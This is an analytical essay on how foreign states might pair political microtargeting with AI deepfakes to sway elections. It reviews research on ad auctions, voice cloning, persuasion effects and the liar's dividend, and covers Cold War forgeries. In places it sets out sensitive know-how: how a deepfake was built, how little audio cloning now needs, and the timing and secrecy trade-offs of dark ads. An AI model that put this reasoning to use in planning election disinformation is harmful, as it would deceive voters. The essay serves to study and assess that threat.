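# How foreign actors could combine political microtargeting with AI-generated deepfakes to influence democratic elections

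## Targeted political advertising, deepfakes and foreign influence operations

Political microtargeting is the use of data about people to choose who sees a political message, to tailor the message to them, or both. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The two techniques have separate origins. American parties developed microtargeting from door-to-door canvassing and postal mail, and campaigns in Canada, Britain and other European countries followed. Deepfakes came from machine-learning research.

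A foreign government could in principle try to sway another country's election by making a deepfake of a candidate and showing it only to the voters most likely to react. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, described this as sending the "right" deepfake to the "right" person, and added, "We are not there yet." Judging whether anyone has done it since requires some terms from advertising, computer graphics and the study of covert propaganda.

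### How microtargeting works

Germany's development ministry (BMZ, 2024) found no widely accepted definition of political microtargeting. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller et al., 2018) describes it as collecting information about people and using it to show them targeted political advertisements. *Data & Democracy*, Dobber's (2020) doctoral thesis on Dutch campaigns, adopts that wording but drops the restriction to the internet, because campaigns now mix online and offline data and can follow one person from phone to television to billboard.

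Microtargeting draws on parties' voter files, shopping and lifestyle records from data brokers (companies that track consumers and sell profiles of them), and social platforms' records of what their users like and click. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold targeting to political campaigns, claimed in its own sales material to have up to 5,000 data points on more than 230 million American voters. Advertisers infer much of what they know about people. In Dobber's example, someone who suddenly looks at baby products is probably a new parent, and a party can act on that guess.

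The advertiser then divides people into groups. Older advertising did this coarsely. A party that bought space in a magazine for young professionals reached all its readers, including those who would never vote for it, with the same message, even though their concerns differed widely. Microtargeting starts from records about individuals and groups people who share a trait that should make them receptive, so a campaign needs only a handful of messages. The campaign has to be right about people, however, and each added inference is another chance to be wrong. Dobber cites earlier work by the political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner, who found that politicians lose votes when their appeals are mistargeted.

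The next two choices are easily confused. Audience selection means deciding who sees a message. One American advertising company offered politicians access to fathers aged 35 to 44 in Texas who visit websites for gun enthusiasts. Those men might see the same ad as everyone else in the state. Tailoring means changing the message to suit its audience, as when a party promotes family aid to families and student benefits to students. Dobber reproduces two ads from the Dutch Socialist Party, one calling for higher wages and the other for lower sales tax, and supposes that the party meant the wage ad for workers and the tax ad for pensioners or people on benefits.

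The distinction matters because most experiments test only audience selection or only tailoring, and a positive result for one is weak evidence for the other. Researchers test audience selection when they show a single video to devout and secular voters, and tailoring when they give each participant a different argument based on what they know about that person. Lawmakers do not always separate the two. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, defines "targeting techniques" as those that address an ad to particular people or exclude them, "usually with tailored content".

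The platform then delivers the ad, and the advertiser loses some control. Before showing a user an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction among all the ads whose audiences include that user, and the highest bidder does not always win. Meta explains in its *Bidding overview* for developers that it weighs the bid together with the probability that the ad will get the response the advertiser wants.

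Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, measured how Facebook's ad auctions affected who saw political messages. They spent about $13,700 on ads and gave Democratic, Republican and neutral ones the same target audiences and budgets. Registered Democrats made up over 65 percent of the people who saw the Democratic ads, 47 percent for the neutral ads and under 40 percent for the Republican ads. They also aimed ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump at the same conservative users. On the first day the Trump ad reached 7,588 people and the Sanders ad 4,772, because Facebook charged $10.98 per thousand views for Trump and $15.39 for Sanders.

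These results describe a small set of ads on one platform in 2019, but they are relevant to foreign deepfakes. A deepfake meant to turn a politician's own supporters away clashes with its audience's views, so a platform that works this way may charge more to deliver it.

Finally, the platform reports how often it showed the ad, how many different people saw it, how many clicked and what it cost, with breakdowns by age, gender and region. (In 2019, Facebook gave no breakdown by political leaning.) An advertiser can use these figures to drop weak ads and spend more on strong ones. But people click for many reasons, and the figures don't include how anyone voted.

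### Kinds of deepfake and what each requires

Forgers faked images and impersonated people with ordinary editing software long before AI tools became popular. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws against misinformation, uses the word "deepfake" only for what AI produces. The boundary is still blurred, since makers combine AI with conventional editing. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) require a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and a material contribution from AI. They place a news photograph with a digitally thinned crowd lower on the scale than a swapped face or a cloned voice. Such a photograph misleads viewers but doesn't attribute false words to anyone.

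The main kinds of deepfake differ in what they change and in what their makers need. The table follows the typology of Gazis and colleagues. Several of its entries on raw materials are based on *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of test videos for deepfake detectors.

| Kind | What it does | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Puts the politician's face on someone else and keeps the original movement, expression and sound | A video of a stand-in and an image of the politician's face |
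| Lip synchronisation | Redraws the mouth to match a new soundtrack | A real video of the politician and an audio track |
| Cloned voice | Produces new speech in the politician's voice | A recording of the voice and a text |
| Portrait animation | Makes a still picture move and talk | One image, plus audio or a video of another person moving |
| Fully generated video | Invents the whole scene | A written description, with no footage of the event |

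Deepfake makers often combine techniques, for instance by cloning a voice and then matching the lips in a video to it. Fully generated video can show a meeting or a crime that never happened, whereas lip synchronisation alters a recording of a real event.

The effort needed to make a deepfake has fallen steeply. In 2019 Dobber and colleagues made a five-second deepfake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat for an experiment on voters. They collected about 25 hours of public video of him and trained a model to predict the shape of his mouth from sound. They then transcribed about 12 hours of his speech from the same footage and trained another model to read any text in his voice. Finally, they ran the fake speech through the mouth model and rebuilt his lips frame by frame. They called making a deepfake "a sizable amount of work", and the flawed result sometimes had a mouth that reminded them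 of a ventriloquist's dummy.

Current systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, with no training on that speaker, according to *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people with a speech disorder. In tests for *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the copy's likeness to the speaker stopped improving after about four seconds of sample speech. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), ratings of likeness rose from 3.87 out of 5 with a two-second sample to 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight.

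Twelve hours is between 5,000 and 11,000 times as much audio as four to eight seconds. However, these are laboratory scores, and more audio eventually stops improving these particular systems, so it is unclear whether the copies would fool voters who have heard the real voice for years.

Face swapping has also become easier. Early programs needed training on each person, while later ones can transfer the face of someone the model has never seen, according to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors. Gazis and colleagues write that an attacker typically has public recordings of the victim, off-the-shelf tools, and platforms on which to spread the result. Recordings of any prominent politician are already online. In October 2026, CBS News described making deepfakes as "a cinch" in *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. Production is less of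 an obstacle than it was in 2019, but an operator still has to put the fake in front of the right people under a believable name, which takes accounts, usually money, and some knowledge of the voters.

### Influence, interference and the trouble with "foreign"

A foreign influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a foreign state, or people working for it, to change what another country's voters think or do. This excludes a state broadcaster that airs its government's views under its own name. Foreign interference is an attempt to disrupt the voting process itself, including the voter rolls, voting machines and vote counts. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide for American election staff, also puts false information and attacks on election systems in separate categories.

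Some cases are hard to classify as influence or interference. CivAI demonstrates how AI can write a fake post, apparently from a real Virginia news outlet, telling voters that they must pay for parking at the polls. The post counts as influence because it does not tamper with voting machines or voter rolls, even though its purpose is to keep people from voting. Institutions also use the terms differently. European Union lawmakers use "interference" for foreign sponsorship of political advertising, which is influence under the definitions here.

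The word "foreign" is harder to apply because a state need not act in its own name. It can pay a consultancy, a public relations firm, an influencer or a company with a local address, and any of these can hire others. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, was formally a private company. The people who post the message may be citizens of the target country, and some may not know who is paying.

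A European regulation tries to address such arrangements by considering who controls the buyer. In the three months before an election or referendum, providers may sell political advertising only to EU citizens, to foreigners who live permanently in the EU and may vote in that election or referendum, and to organisations established in the EU that are not controlled by a non-EU entity. Control can rest on ownership, on rights to a company's assets, or on contracts that give someone decisive influence over its decisions. These tests are sensible, but they depend on documents that a platform or a journalist may never see.

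Attribution, or identifying who is behind an operation, should include a stated degree of confidence. Investigators may be certain that a network of accounts is fake, fairly confident that its operators are in a particular country, and unsure whether that country's government ordered the operation.

### Paid reach, organic reach and dark ads

Paid reach is the number of people who see political material online because an advertiser bought space for it. Organic reach is the number who see it because an account posted it and others shared it. A deepfake can gain both, starting as an ad and then spreading through shares to people its maker did not target.

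Whether a foreign actor uses paid ads or organic posts affects what investigators can prove. An ad leaves a record of the payer, the amount paid and the audience, although the payer may be a front. An organic post leaves a public trace but seldom a record of anyone choosing its audience. Its author may still have targeted particular people, for example by writing in a minority language or posting in a group for veterans, but outsiders can only infer that intention from the pattern of posts.

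A dark ad is an advertisement visible only to the audience chosen for it. Dobber argues that such ads lack two protections of older campaigning: a doorstep canvasser had to lie to someone's face, and anybody with a television could check a broadcast. Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the US Federal Election Commission in 2019, wanted platforms to limit narrow targeting so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond". Deepfakes make the problem worse, because a politician cannot deny a recording that neither the campaign nor any reporter has come across. According to the European Commission, rules that have applied in full since 10 October 2025 require political ads in the EU to carry labels that show who paid for them.

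### Three conditions for a combined campaign

A campaign counts as a foreign operation that combines microtargeting with deepfakes only if it meets three conditions at once:

1. A foreign actor: a foreign state, or people working for it, ran the campaign, and someone has attributed it with a stated degree of confidence.
2. Synthetic media: the campaign used video, audio or images that AI made or altered. A deepfake of a real person is the full case, and AI-written text alone falls short.
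3. Deliberate targeting: the operators chose which voters would see the material, or changed it to suit them. Ordinary spread through shares falls short.

Real cases often involve only one or two of the three elements of foreign actors, microtargeting and deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping that October. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, with some success. The actor was foreign, but the operation impersonated no real person and targeted news outlets rather than groups of voters. Other cases involve deepfakes but no foreign actor. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) treats a deepfake from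 the contest between the Texas politicians Ken Paxton and James Talarico, which came out of domestic politics, as a warning about AI-made campaign ads.

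## The argument that targeting makes deepfakes more effective

The amplification claim holds that a deepfake has more effect when its maker sends it to the voters most susceptible to it. Dobber and colleagues argued for it in 2020 by comparing a deepfake with a gaffe, an embarrassing remark that a politician really made. A rival can publicise a gaffe but cannot choose its content, whereas the maker of a deepfake decides who appears and what they say, and so can choose an audience first and then invent a scandal to suit it.

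Dobber and colleagues also thought poor targeting might explain why Christopher Bail and other researchers found no evidence that Russian accounts on Twitter changed Americans' political attitudes in late 2017. They pointed out that the people who engaged with the accounts already held highly polarised views. But the finding could also simply mean that such posts persuade hardly anyone.

The argument has five premises:

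1. Some voters are more susceptible than others to a given fake.
2. Data can identify those voters.
3. AI makes it cheap to produce many versions.
4. A narrow audience contains fewer people who would expose the fake.
5. Measured responses let the sender improve it.

Each premise is open to an objection, and some of them undercut one another.

### Finding the susceptible voters

To be swayed by a deepfake of a politician, a voter has to believe it, care about what it shows, and hold an opinion that could still change. People who already dislike the politician have little support to withdraw, and committed supporters may not withdraw theirs. The best audience for most deepfakes is therefore the voters in between, who may be few.

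Researchers disagree about why people believe false news. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of Sudan, describes two explanations. One links belief in false news to low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, regardless of a person's ideology. In the other, political identity shapes what people remember and how they judge evidence. A foreign operator could guess someone's political identity from a voter file or from the pages they like, but voter files don't show how carefully people think.

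Voters may also differ less in how they respond to persuasion than the argument assumes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites recent research in which persuasive information moved people from different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If deepfakes work that way, targeting them would add little, because almost any audience would respond about as well.

Data can sort people into groups. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, report that language models can infer someone's political preferences from a single tweet. But a campaign that knows a person's group may still not know what would change that person's mind. Dobber and colleagues cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who found that campaigns can win over persuadable voters with conflicting loyalties, but that finding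 them takes much more work than running "big data" through a computer. Extra data may not help much either. MIT News quotes the researcher David Rand on a 2023 study of tailored political messages, in which targeting on one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting on several.

Errors also compound when targeting relies on more than one trait. Suppose an operator needs to know both a voter's religion and past party choice, and guesses each correctly 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both guesses are right for only 64 percent of the audience.

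### Attention against loyalty

Psychology offers two conflicting predictions about how a deepfake affects the people it targets. The first is that it will influence them more than other viewers, because people pay closer attention to messages about things that matter to them, and a message they have thought about is more likely to influence them. Dobber and colleagues take this reasoning from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. It implies that a deepfake of a minister mocking farmers should affect farmers more than anyone else. But attentive viewers are also better able to notice that the lips don't match the words.

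The other prediction is that loyal voters would resist the deepfake through motivated reasoning, which means explaining away information that conflicts with one's loyalties or beliefs. A farmer who has voted for the minister's party for thirty years may decide that the clip lacks context, that the minister was joking, or that someone forged it. Because the clip is forged, a habit that usually makes voters worse informed would protect them here.

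The two predictions conflict for the politician's own supporters, whose support an attacker most wants to weaken. To reconcile them, Dobber and colleagues borrow the idea of an "affective tipping point" from the political scientist David Redlawsk and his co-authors. Loyal voters explain away bad news until they reach this point. A fake that touches something a supporter cares about deeply might be upsetting enough to push that person past it at once.

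The idea is plausible, but it fits almost any result, because whether supporters had reached the tipping point is judged by whether they believed the fake. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand how upsetting a fake must be to push them past that point. Schiff and colleagues cite research suggesting that different groups respond to persuasion in much the same way. If so, loyalty protects supporters less than the theory of motivated reasoning implies, but an attacker also has less reason to single them out.

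### A worked example with invented figures

All figures in this example are invented. The number of people a video persuades is the number who see it multiplied by its average effect. An effect of 0.5 percentage points means that one viewer in 200 ends up on the sender's side because of the video.

| Plan (all figures invented) | People reached | Effect in points | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
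| One video for everyone | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| One tailored version for a small group | 50,000 | 1 | 500 |
| One tailored version, with the effect it needs to match the general video | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Twenty tailored versions for twenty groups | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

A sender who narrows the audience to a twentieth of its size needs twenty times the effect per person to shift as many votes. Research on American campaign advertising suggests that this is unlikely. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 ads that left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. On average an ad moved vote choice, measured immediately afterwards, by 2.3 points in the 2018 races below presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. They expected much smaller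 effects outside a survey. To match an ad that moved the full audience by half a point, a targeted ad would have to move its smaller audience by ten points, more than four times the largest of those averages. A deepfake might be more shocking than an ordinary ad, but it would have to be far more shocking to have that effect.

Twenty versions together reach as many people as the single video, so tailoring only has to raise the effect. If each version still has an effect of 0.5 points, the plan moves 5,000 people, the same number as the single video, and the sender gains nothing from making nineteen more videos.

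Whether the extra versions are worth making also depends on what they cost. Suppose it costs $10,000 to show videos to a million people, however many versions there are, and that a single video moves 5,000 of them while twenty versions move 10,000. If each version costs $5,000 to make, the single video costs $3 per person moved and the twenty versions cost $11. If each version costs $100, the single video costs $2.02 per person moved and the twenty versions cost $1.20. The two plans cost the same per person moved when each version costs about $556.

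AI helps the argument most by making persuasive content faster and cheaper to produce. Summerfield and colleagues thought in 2024 that language models were roughly as persuasive as people, and that their greatest potential lay in producing persuasive content quickly and cheaply. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) cite a forecast that lower costs will enlarge existing influence operations and draw in new ones, including firms that sell propaganda as a service. They add that AI may change little, for instance because both sides use it and their efforts cancel out.

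Cheap production does not make targeting more accurate. Suppose the sender puts only 60 percent of people in the right group, and the wrong version has no effect on the rest. The average effect falls to 0.6 points, and the twenty versions move 6,000 people. If the wrong version instead irritates people and moves them 0.5 points away from the sender, the average falls to 0.4 points and the twenty versions move 4,000 people, fewer than the single video. Dobber and colleagues similarly judged in 2020 that hundreds of tailored deepfakes were out of reach, mainly because correct targeting was difficult, and that a malicious actor would do better to spread one upsetting fake widely.

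Tailoring a deepfake is also harder than tailoring an ordinary ad. A party can draw on its real policies, but a forger who wants twenty versions has to invent twenty events. The politician may be able to disprove any one of them, and twenty scandals in a month look suspicious. The forger could use one fake and change only the caption, but then there is less reason to expect targeting to double the effect.

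*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) offers some theoretical support for targeting. In its simulated electorate, targeted campaigns were more efficient and easier to adapt than broad ones. The targeted campaigns gained by approaching voters who already leaned towards the candidate, an advantage that a deepfake lacks when it is meant to discredit a politician among their own supporters.

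### Secrecy and feedback

A dark ad with an audience of 50,000 is more likely to escape the notice of journalists and fact-checkers than a video shown to everyone. In *Deep Fakes*, an influential law review article, Chesney and Citron (2019) doubted that detection software on social media would protect people from fakes with "narrow or even isolated distribution". Outsiders struggle to see such material. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) relied on about 13,500 volunteers who let software record the Facebook ads on their screens in 2016.

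But a single recipient can record the video and post it. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one viewer in 10,000 recognises the fake and reports it, and that viewers act independently. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90 percent with an audience of 1,000 and below 1 percent with an audience of 50,000. The plan with twenty versions reaches a million people and would produce about 100 reports, any of which could lead journalists to the other versions. A campaign that uses many versions to recover its reach therefore loses most of its secrecy.

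The choice of audience changes these odds, though not always in the sender's favour. People who dislike the politician are less likely to question the fake, but the sender gains little by persuading them. The sender gains more by persuading supporters, but they are the most likely to alert the politician's campaign.

The sender may need secrecy only until the polls close. Chesney and Citron call the last days before a vote a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they cannot take back. They give the 2017 French presidential election as an example of bad timing. Russian operatives released stolen documents, some altered, to damage Emmanuel Macron, but the effort fizzled partly because Macron's team and the media had enough time to point out its flaws.

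Exposing a targeted deepfake may not fully undo its effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-up messages warned people about ads tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads remained more persuasive. However, the studies did not test deepfakes, and learning that an ad is targeted is different from learning that it is false.

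One argument is that feedback lets a sender improve a mediocre fake. Jones and Bergen suggest that the click data advertisers already use to choose between ads could also train an AI system to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues found that some ads were about 50 percent more persuasive than average and others about 50 percent less. In their simulations, the best strategy was to spend over a tenth of the media budget on testing ads.

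Their results also weaken the first two premises. They found that the features commonly thought to make an ad persuasive, such as its tone, its messenger and the emotions it stirs, predicted very little. Features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 races were not associated with them in the equivalent 2020 races. If American professionals cannot tell beforehand which ad will persuade American voters, a foreign operator is unlikely to know which fake suits which group. Testing also mainly benefited campaigns with enough money to run the winning ad widely, which doesn't fit a plan that depends on small audiences.

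Small audiences make testing difficult. In the invented example, the sender would need about 157,000 people per version to tell whether a version has an effect of 1 point or 0.5, but each version has an audience of only 50,000. The 157,000 estimate assumes that opinion is split about evenly and uses the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of spotting a real difference). Surveying people's views before and after can reduce the number needed, and even a rough test improves the odds of picking the better version.

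### Lowering turnout and deepening division

The objections seem weaker when the sender wants to discourage people from voting rather than change their opinions. Voters can stay at home without giving up any belief or loyalty, so motivated reasoning protects them less. Kim and colleagues sorted suppression ads from 2016 into calls to boycott the election, false information about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate on the voter's own side. Attacks of this last kind can exploit loyalty because they appear to come from a disappointed member of the same group. Kim and colleagues found lower turnout among people who saw suppression ads, though the average difference was small and they urged caution about its cause. Deepfakes could be used in the same way, and Schiff and colleagues mention an Indian election in which deepfakes discouraged the supporters of opposing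 parties from voting. Keeping a voter at home gains less than winning one over, since it changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

Deepening division also avoids the conflict between relevance and loyalty. The sender gives each side a fake that confirms what it already thinks of the other, such as a police officer using racial slurs for one audience and a community leader calling for violence against the police for another. Chesney and Citron give both examples and argue that video could move people to act, even to riot, where written words would not. One objection is that people who already despise each other have little room to become more hostile, as with the polarised Americans who engaged with the Russian accounts on Twitter. The argument therefore depends on fakes changing what people do, even if their opinions stay the same.

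### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from the existence of deepfakes. Once people know that anyone can forge a recording, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake. They warned that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so campaigns to raise awareness could increase it.

Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of an embarrassing statement that a politician, no longer active, had actually made. In three experiments everyone read about it, and in the other two some people watched it on video. Some participants then read a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation. In one version the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the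 other the politician blamed political opponents.

After a written story, the claims raised support for the politician across four experiments, by 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists call 0.2 a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

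Three of four tests found no significant gain after a video. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. People evidently still trusted video more than text. However, those experiments ended before convincing AI video became widely available, and awareness of deepfakes was already rising. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent when it was repeated in late 2022. The gain after a video may have grown since then.

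Targeting is of limited use to a foreign operator who wants voters to doubt genuine recordings. Attacks on opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, so choosing the audience could help but is not necessary. Secrecy does not help the operator, who benefits when journalists expose a fake because the exposure teaches the public that recordings can be faked.

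### What only experiments can settle

Whether targeting makes deepfakes more persuasive depends on how much more a tailored fake moves its audience than the best general one would, and that difference has to be measured. Experiments on ordinary political messages have had mixed results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small advantage for ads matched to personality. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for AI messages matched to demographic and political traits. Hackenburg and Margetts later wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that future experiments might well find one. None of these papers tested deepfakes. In the invented example, the size of the advantage determines whether twenty versions move 5,000 people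 or 10,000.

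## How this differs from older foreign propaganda

Foreign governments sent forged material to chosen groups decades before anyone could buy a voter profile or clone a voice. The Soviet Union called its covert efforts to influence other countries' policies "active measures". According to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (April 1983), American officials told a Senate committee in 1961 that they had identified 31 communist forgeries. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had a disinformation department called Service A. The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* describes the use of stolen official stationery and copied signatures of American officials.

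A second U.S. State Department paper called *Soviet Active Measures* (September 1983) covers operations in Africa. Disinformation there accused the American ambassador to Nigeria of directing an assassination plot and the ambassador to Ghana of organising a coup. It also alleged close military cooperation between the United States and South Africa, with forged documents as evidence. Two other operations from the same decade are documented well enough to show who made them, how they spread and how they were discovered.

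### The forged Klan letters of 1984

In early July 1984, weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics, national Olympic committees in Asia and Africa received letters, signed in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, that threatened to shoot or lynch their athletes. The Soviet Union had announced in May that it would boycott the Games, citing poor security. The CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984), a secret memo dated 17 July, listed 11 recipients, from Malaysia and Japan to Senegal and Zambia. CIA analysts believed that Moscow wanted to support its claim about security, keep teams away and discredit the United States.

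The CIA pointed to grammatical errors that a native speaker would not make and to a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux". The sender also had the committees' correct addresses, including some post office box numbers. None of the pro-Soviet states already boycotting the Games, such as Ethiopia and Vietnam, had received a letter. Moscow had no reason to frighten them, so the choice of recipients suggested that Moscow was the sender.

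The State Department said within weeks that the letters "bear all the hallmarks of a disinformation campaign", as the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported, but did not accuse the Soviet government. On 6 August the US attorney general and the director of the FBI named the KGB and put the number of countries at 20. They refused to give details (Barbash, *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*, 1984), so the public had to take the attribution on trust. According to Sports Illustrated's *Past Interference* (2020), the FBI had a source inside the KGB who had helped to prepare the letters, and officials feared that publishing the evidence would get the source killed.

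The letters failed. The organisers telephoned African sports ministers and, with the government's permission, told recipients that the letters were fakes. Of the 44 African countries that could have competed, Ethiopia and Angola stayed away in solidarity with the Soviet Union, and Libya withdrew in a dispute over its journalists. Sports Illustrated does not attribute any of these absences to the threats.

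### The KGB's AIDS story

The other operation began in July 1983, when the *Patriot*, an Indian daily that served as a KGB front, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist". The letter claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. It tailored the story to Indian readers by claiming that the Americans were running similar experiments in Pakistan, so the disease might soon cross the border. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring give this account in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, named after the campaign's codename in the Stasi, East Germany's security service.

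The earliest conclusive proof of a campaign is a telegram sent two years later, in September 1985, in which the KGB (1985) told its Bulgarian counterpart that it aimed to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments. The following month a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, ran the story and cited the planted *Patriot* letter as a foreign source, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

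The campaign fitted its message to each audience's grievance or fear. In 1986 it gained a study by Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli, which argued that American researchers had built the virus. Copies circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, in a brochure whose title called AIDS a "USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". Western scientists were arguing, correctly, that the virus came from Africa, and many Africans took this as blame. Within weeks the Segals' thesis had spread through newspapers in Africa, India and elsewhere, according to Selvage's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (MIT Press Reader, 2020). Meanwhile, Bulgarian and Czechoslovak officers spread leaflets near American bases in NATO countries, claiming that the soldiers were infecting local people.

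Historians disagree about how much the Stasi contributed to this. Its officers boasted to the Bulgarians about their role, but Segal always said that he had started the research unprompted, and some scholars conclude that he acted independently of any security service. The Stasi's foreign branch destroyed about 90 percent of its files in 1989 and 1990, so the question may remain unresolved.

American officials fought the story in public. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) printed a cartoon about the Pentagon and AIDS from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, on its cover. Selvage credits years of such exposure with pressing Moscow to limit its campaigns, and Russian intelligence admitted the KGB's role in 1992. By then the story was spreading without the KGB. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe conspiracy theories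 about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick, and his government delayed effective treatment. By one estimate, the delay caused up to 300,000 additional deaths. The KGB bears only part of the responsibility, because by 1983 some Americans had already accused their own government of creating the virus.

The sender of the forged Klan letters chose each recipient, and the letters changed nothing. The AIDS story went to anyone who would print it and was still circulating after the Soviet Union collapsed. These two cases suggest that precise targeting matters less than how easily people can check a claim, though they cannot show that targeting is useless. An Olympic committee could telephone Los Angeles to check a letter, but no one in 1986 could quickly prove where a new virus came from. A deepfake of a living politician is closer to the Klan letters, since the politician can deny it if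 they find out in time.

### Levin's record of election interventions

Neither operation was an attempt to swing an election. The main record of such attempts is a dataset by the political scientist Dov Levin. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counts a case when a state intentionally acts to help or hurt one side in another country's election, at significant cost or risk. Funding a campaign, publicly threatening to cut off aid and secretly spreading scandal all qualify, but a photo opportunity with a candidate does not.

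Levin began with lists of alleged CIA activities and with notes on KGB files that the archivist Vasili Mitrokhin had smuggled to the West. He then checked each case against declassified papers, congressional inquiries, memoirs and newspaper archives. A covert case needed at least one strong source, such as an official admission or testimony from someone who had taken part. He found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They took place in about one in nine competitive national elections, and 64 percent were covert.

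In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Levin compared incumbents' vote shares in 698 elections across 121 countries, allowing for economic growth, the previous result and other influences. He estimated that a great power's help raised the vote share of the side it favoured by about 3 percentage points. His standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 points.

A foreign deepfake campaign would normally be covert, and the evidence that covert interventions work is weaker. In Levin's main model, they have an estimated effect of 2.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 5.4 points for overt ones. He reasons that a government acting openly can promise or threaten a whole electorate, while secret help has to stay small. The data only weakly support a difference, because if the two estimates are roughly independent, the gap between them is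 about 1.2 times its standard error, well short of the usual threshold of two.

The most serious objection is that great powers choose where to intervene. If they mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, the 3-point effect would partly reflect their choice of candidates. Levin answers that likely winners tend to refuse foreign help because it comes with obligations. He also repeated the analysis on 139 elections matched for similar conditions and found an effect of 3.5 points. But matching can only account for factors that have been measured, and an embassy may know things about a race that aren't in any dataset.

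The Soviet and Russian cases alone give a similar estimate, but there are too few of them for it to be statistically significant. A rival dataset, which combines covert help in elections with coups and support for friendly regimes, yields no significant effect on votes. Levin fairly objects that this dataset mixes unlike things, but his own measure also combines cash, threats, roads built before polling day and forged scandals, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of forgeries alone.

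*Russian Foreign Election Interventions Since 1991* (Way and Casey, 2018) reached a more sceptical view by judging cases one at a time. It lists 27 Russian interventions up to 2017. In 14 of them the outcome was at least partly what Moscow wanted, and in 5 of those 14 Way and Casey saw some evidence that Russia had contributed. They call this assessment "admittedly subjective". Both their result and Levin's can be true, because a shift of 2 or 3 points decides only close races. Levin estimates that covert Soviet help saved the Indian Congress party about 11 seats in 1977, when it lost more than 150.

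### Six differences between old forgeries and targeted deepfakes

The table sets the two Cold War operations beside a deepfake that a foreign state shows to selected voters.

| Dimension | Cold War forgeries | Targeted deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per version | A writer, materials and an outlet for each version | Low, once the operator has a recording of the politician |
| Precision of the audience | Twenty committees by post, or whole regions through the press | Individual voters, grouped by traits that are often guesses |
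| Speed | Weeks for the letters, years for the AIDS story | Potentially hours or days |
| Feedback | Press coverage and officers' own reports | Counts of views and clicks |
| Visibility to those who might rebut | High | Low for a dark ad, until a viewer shares it |
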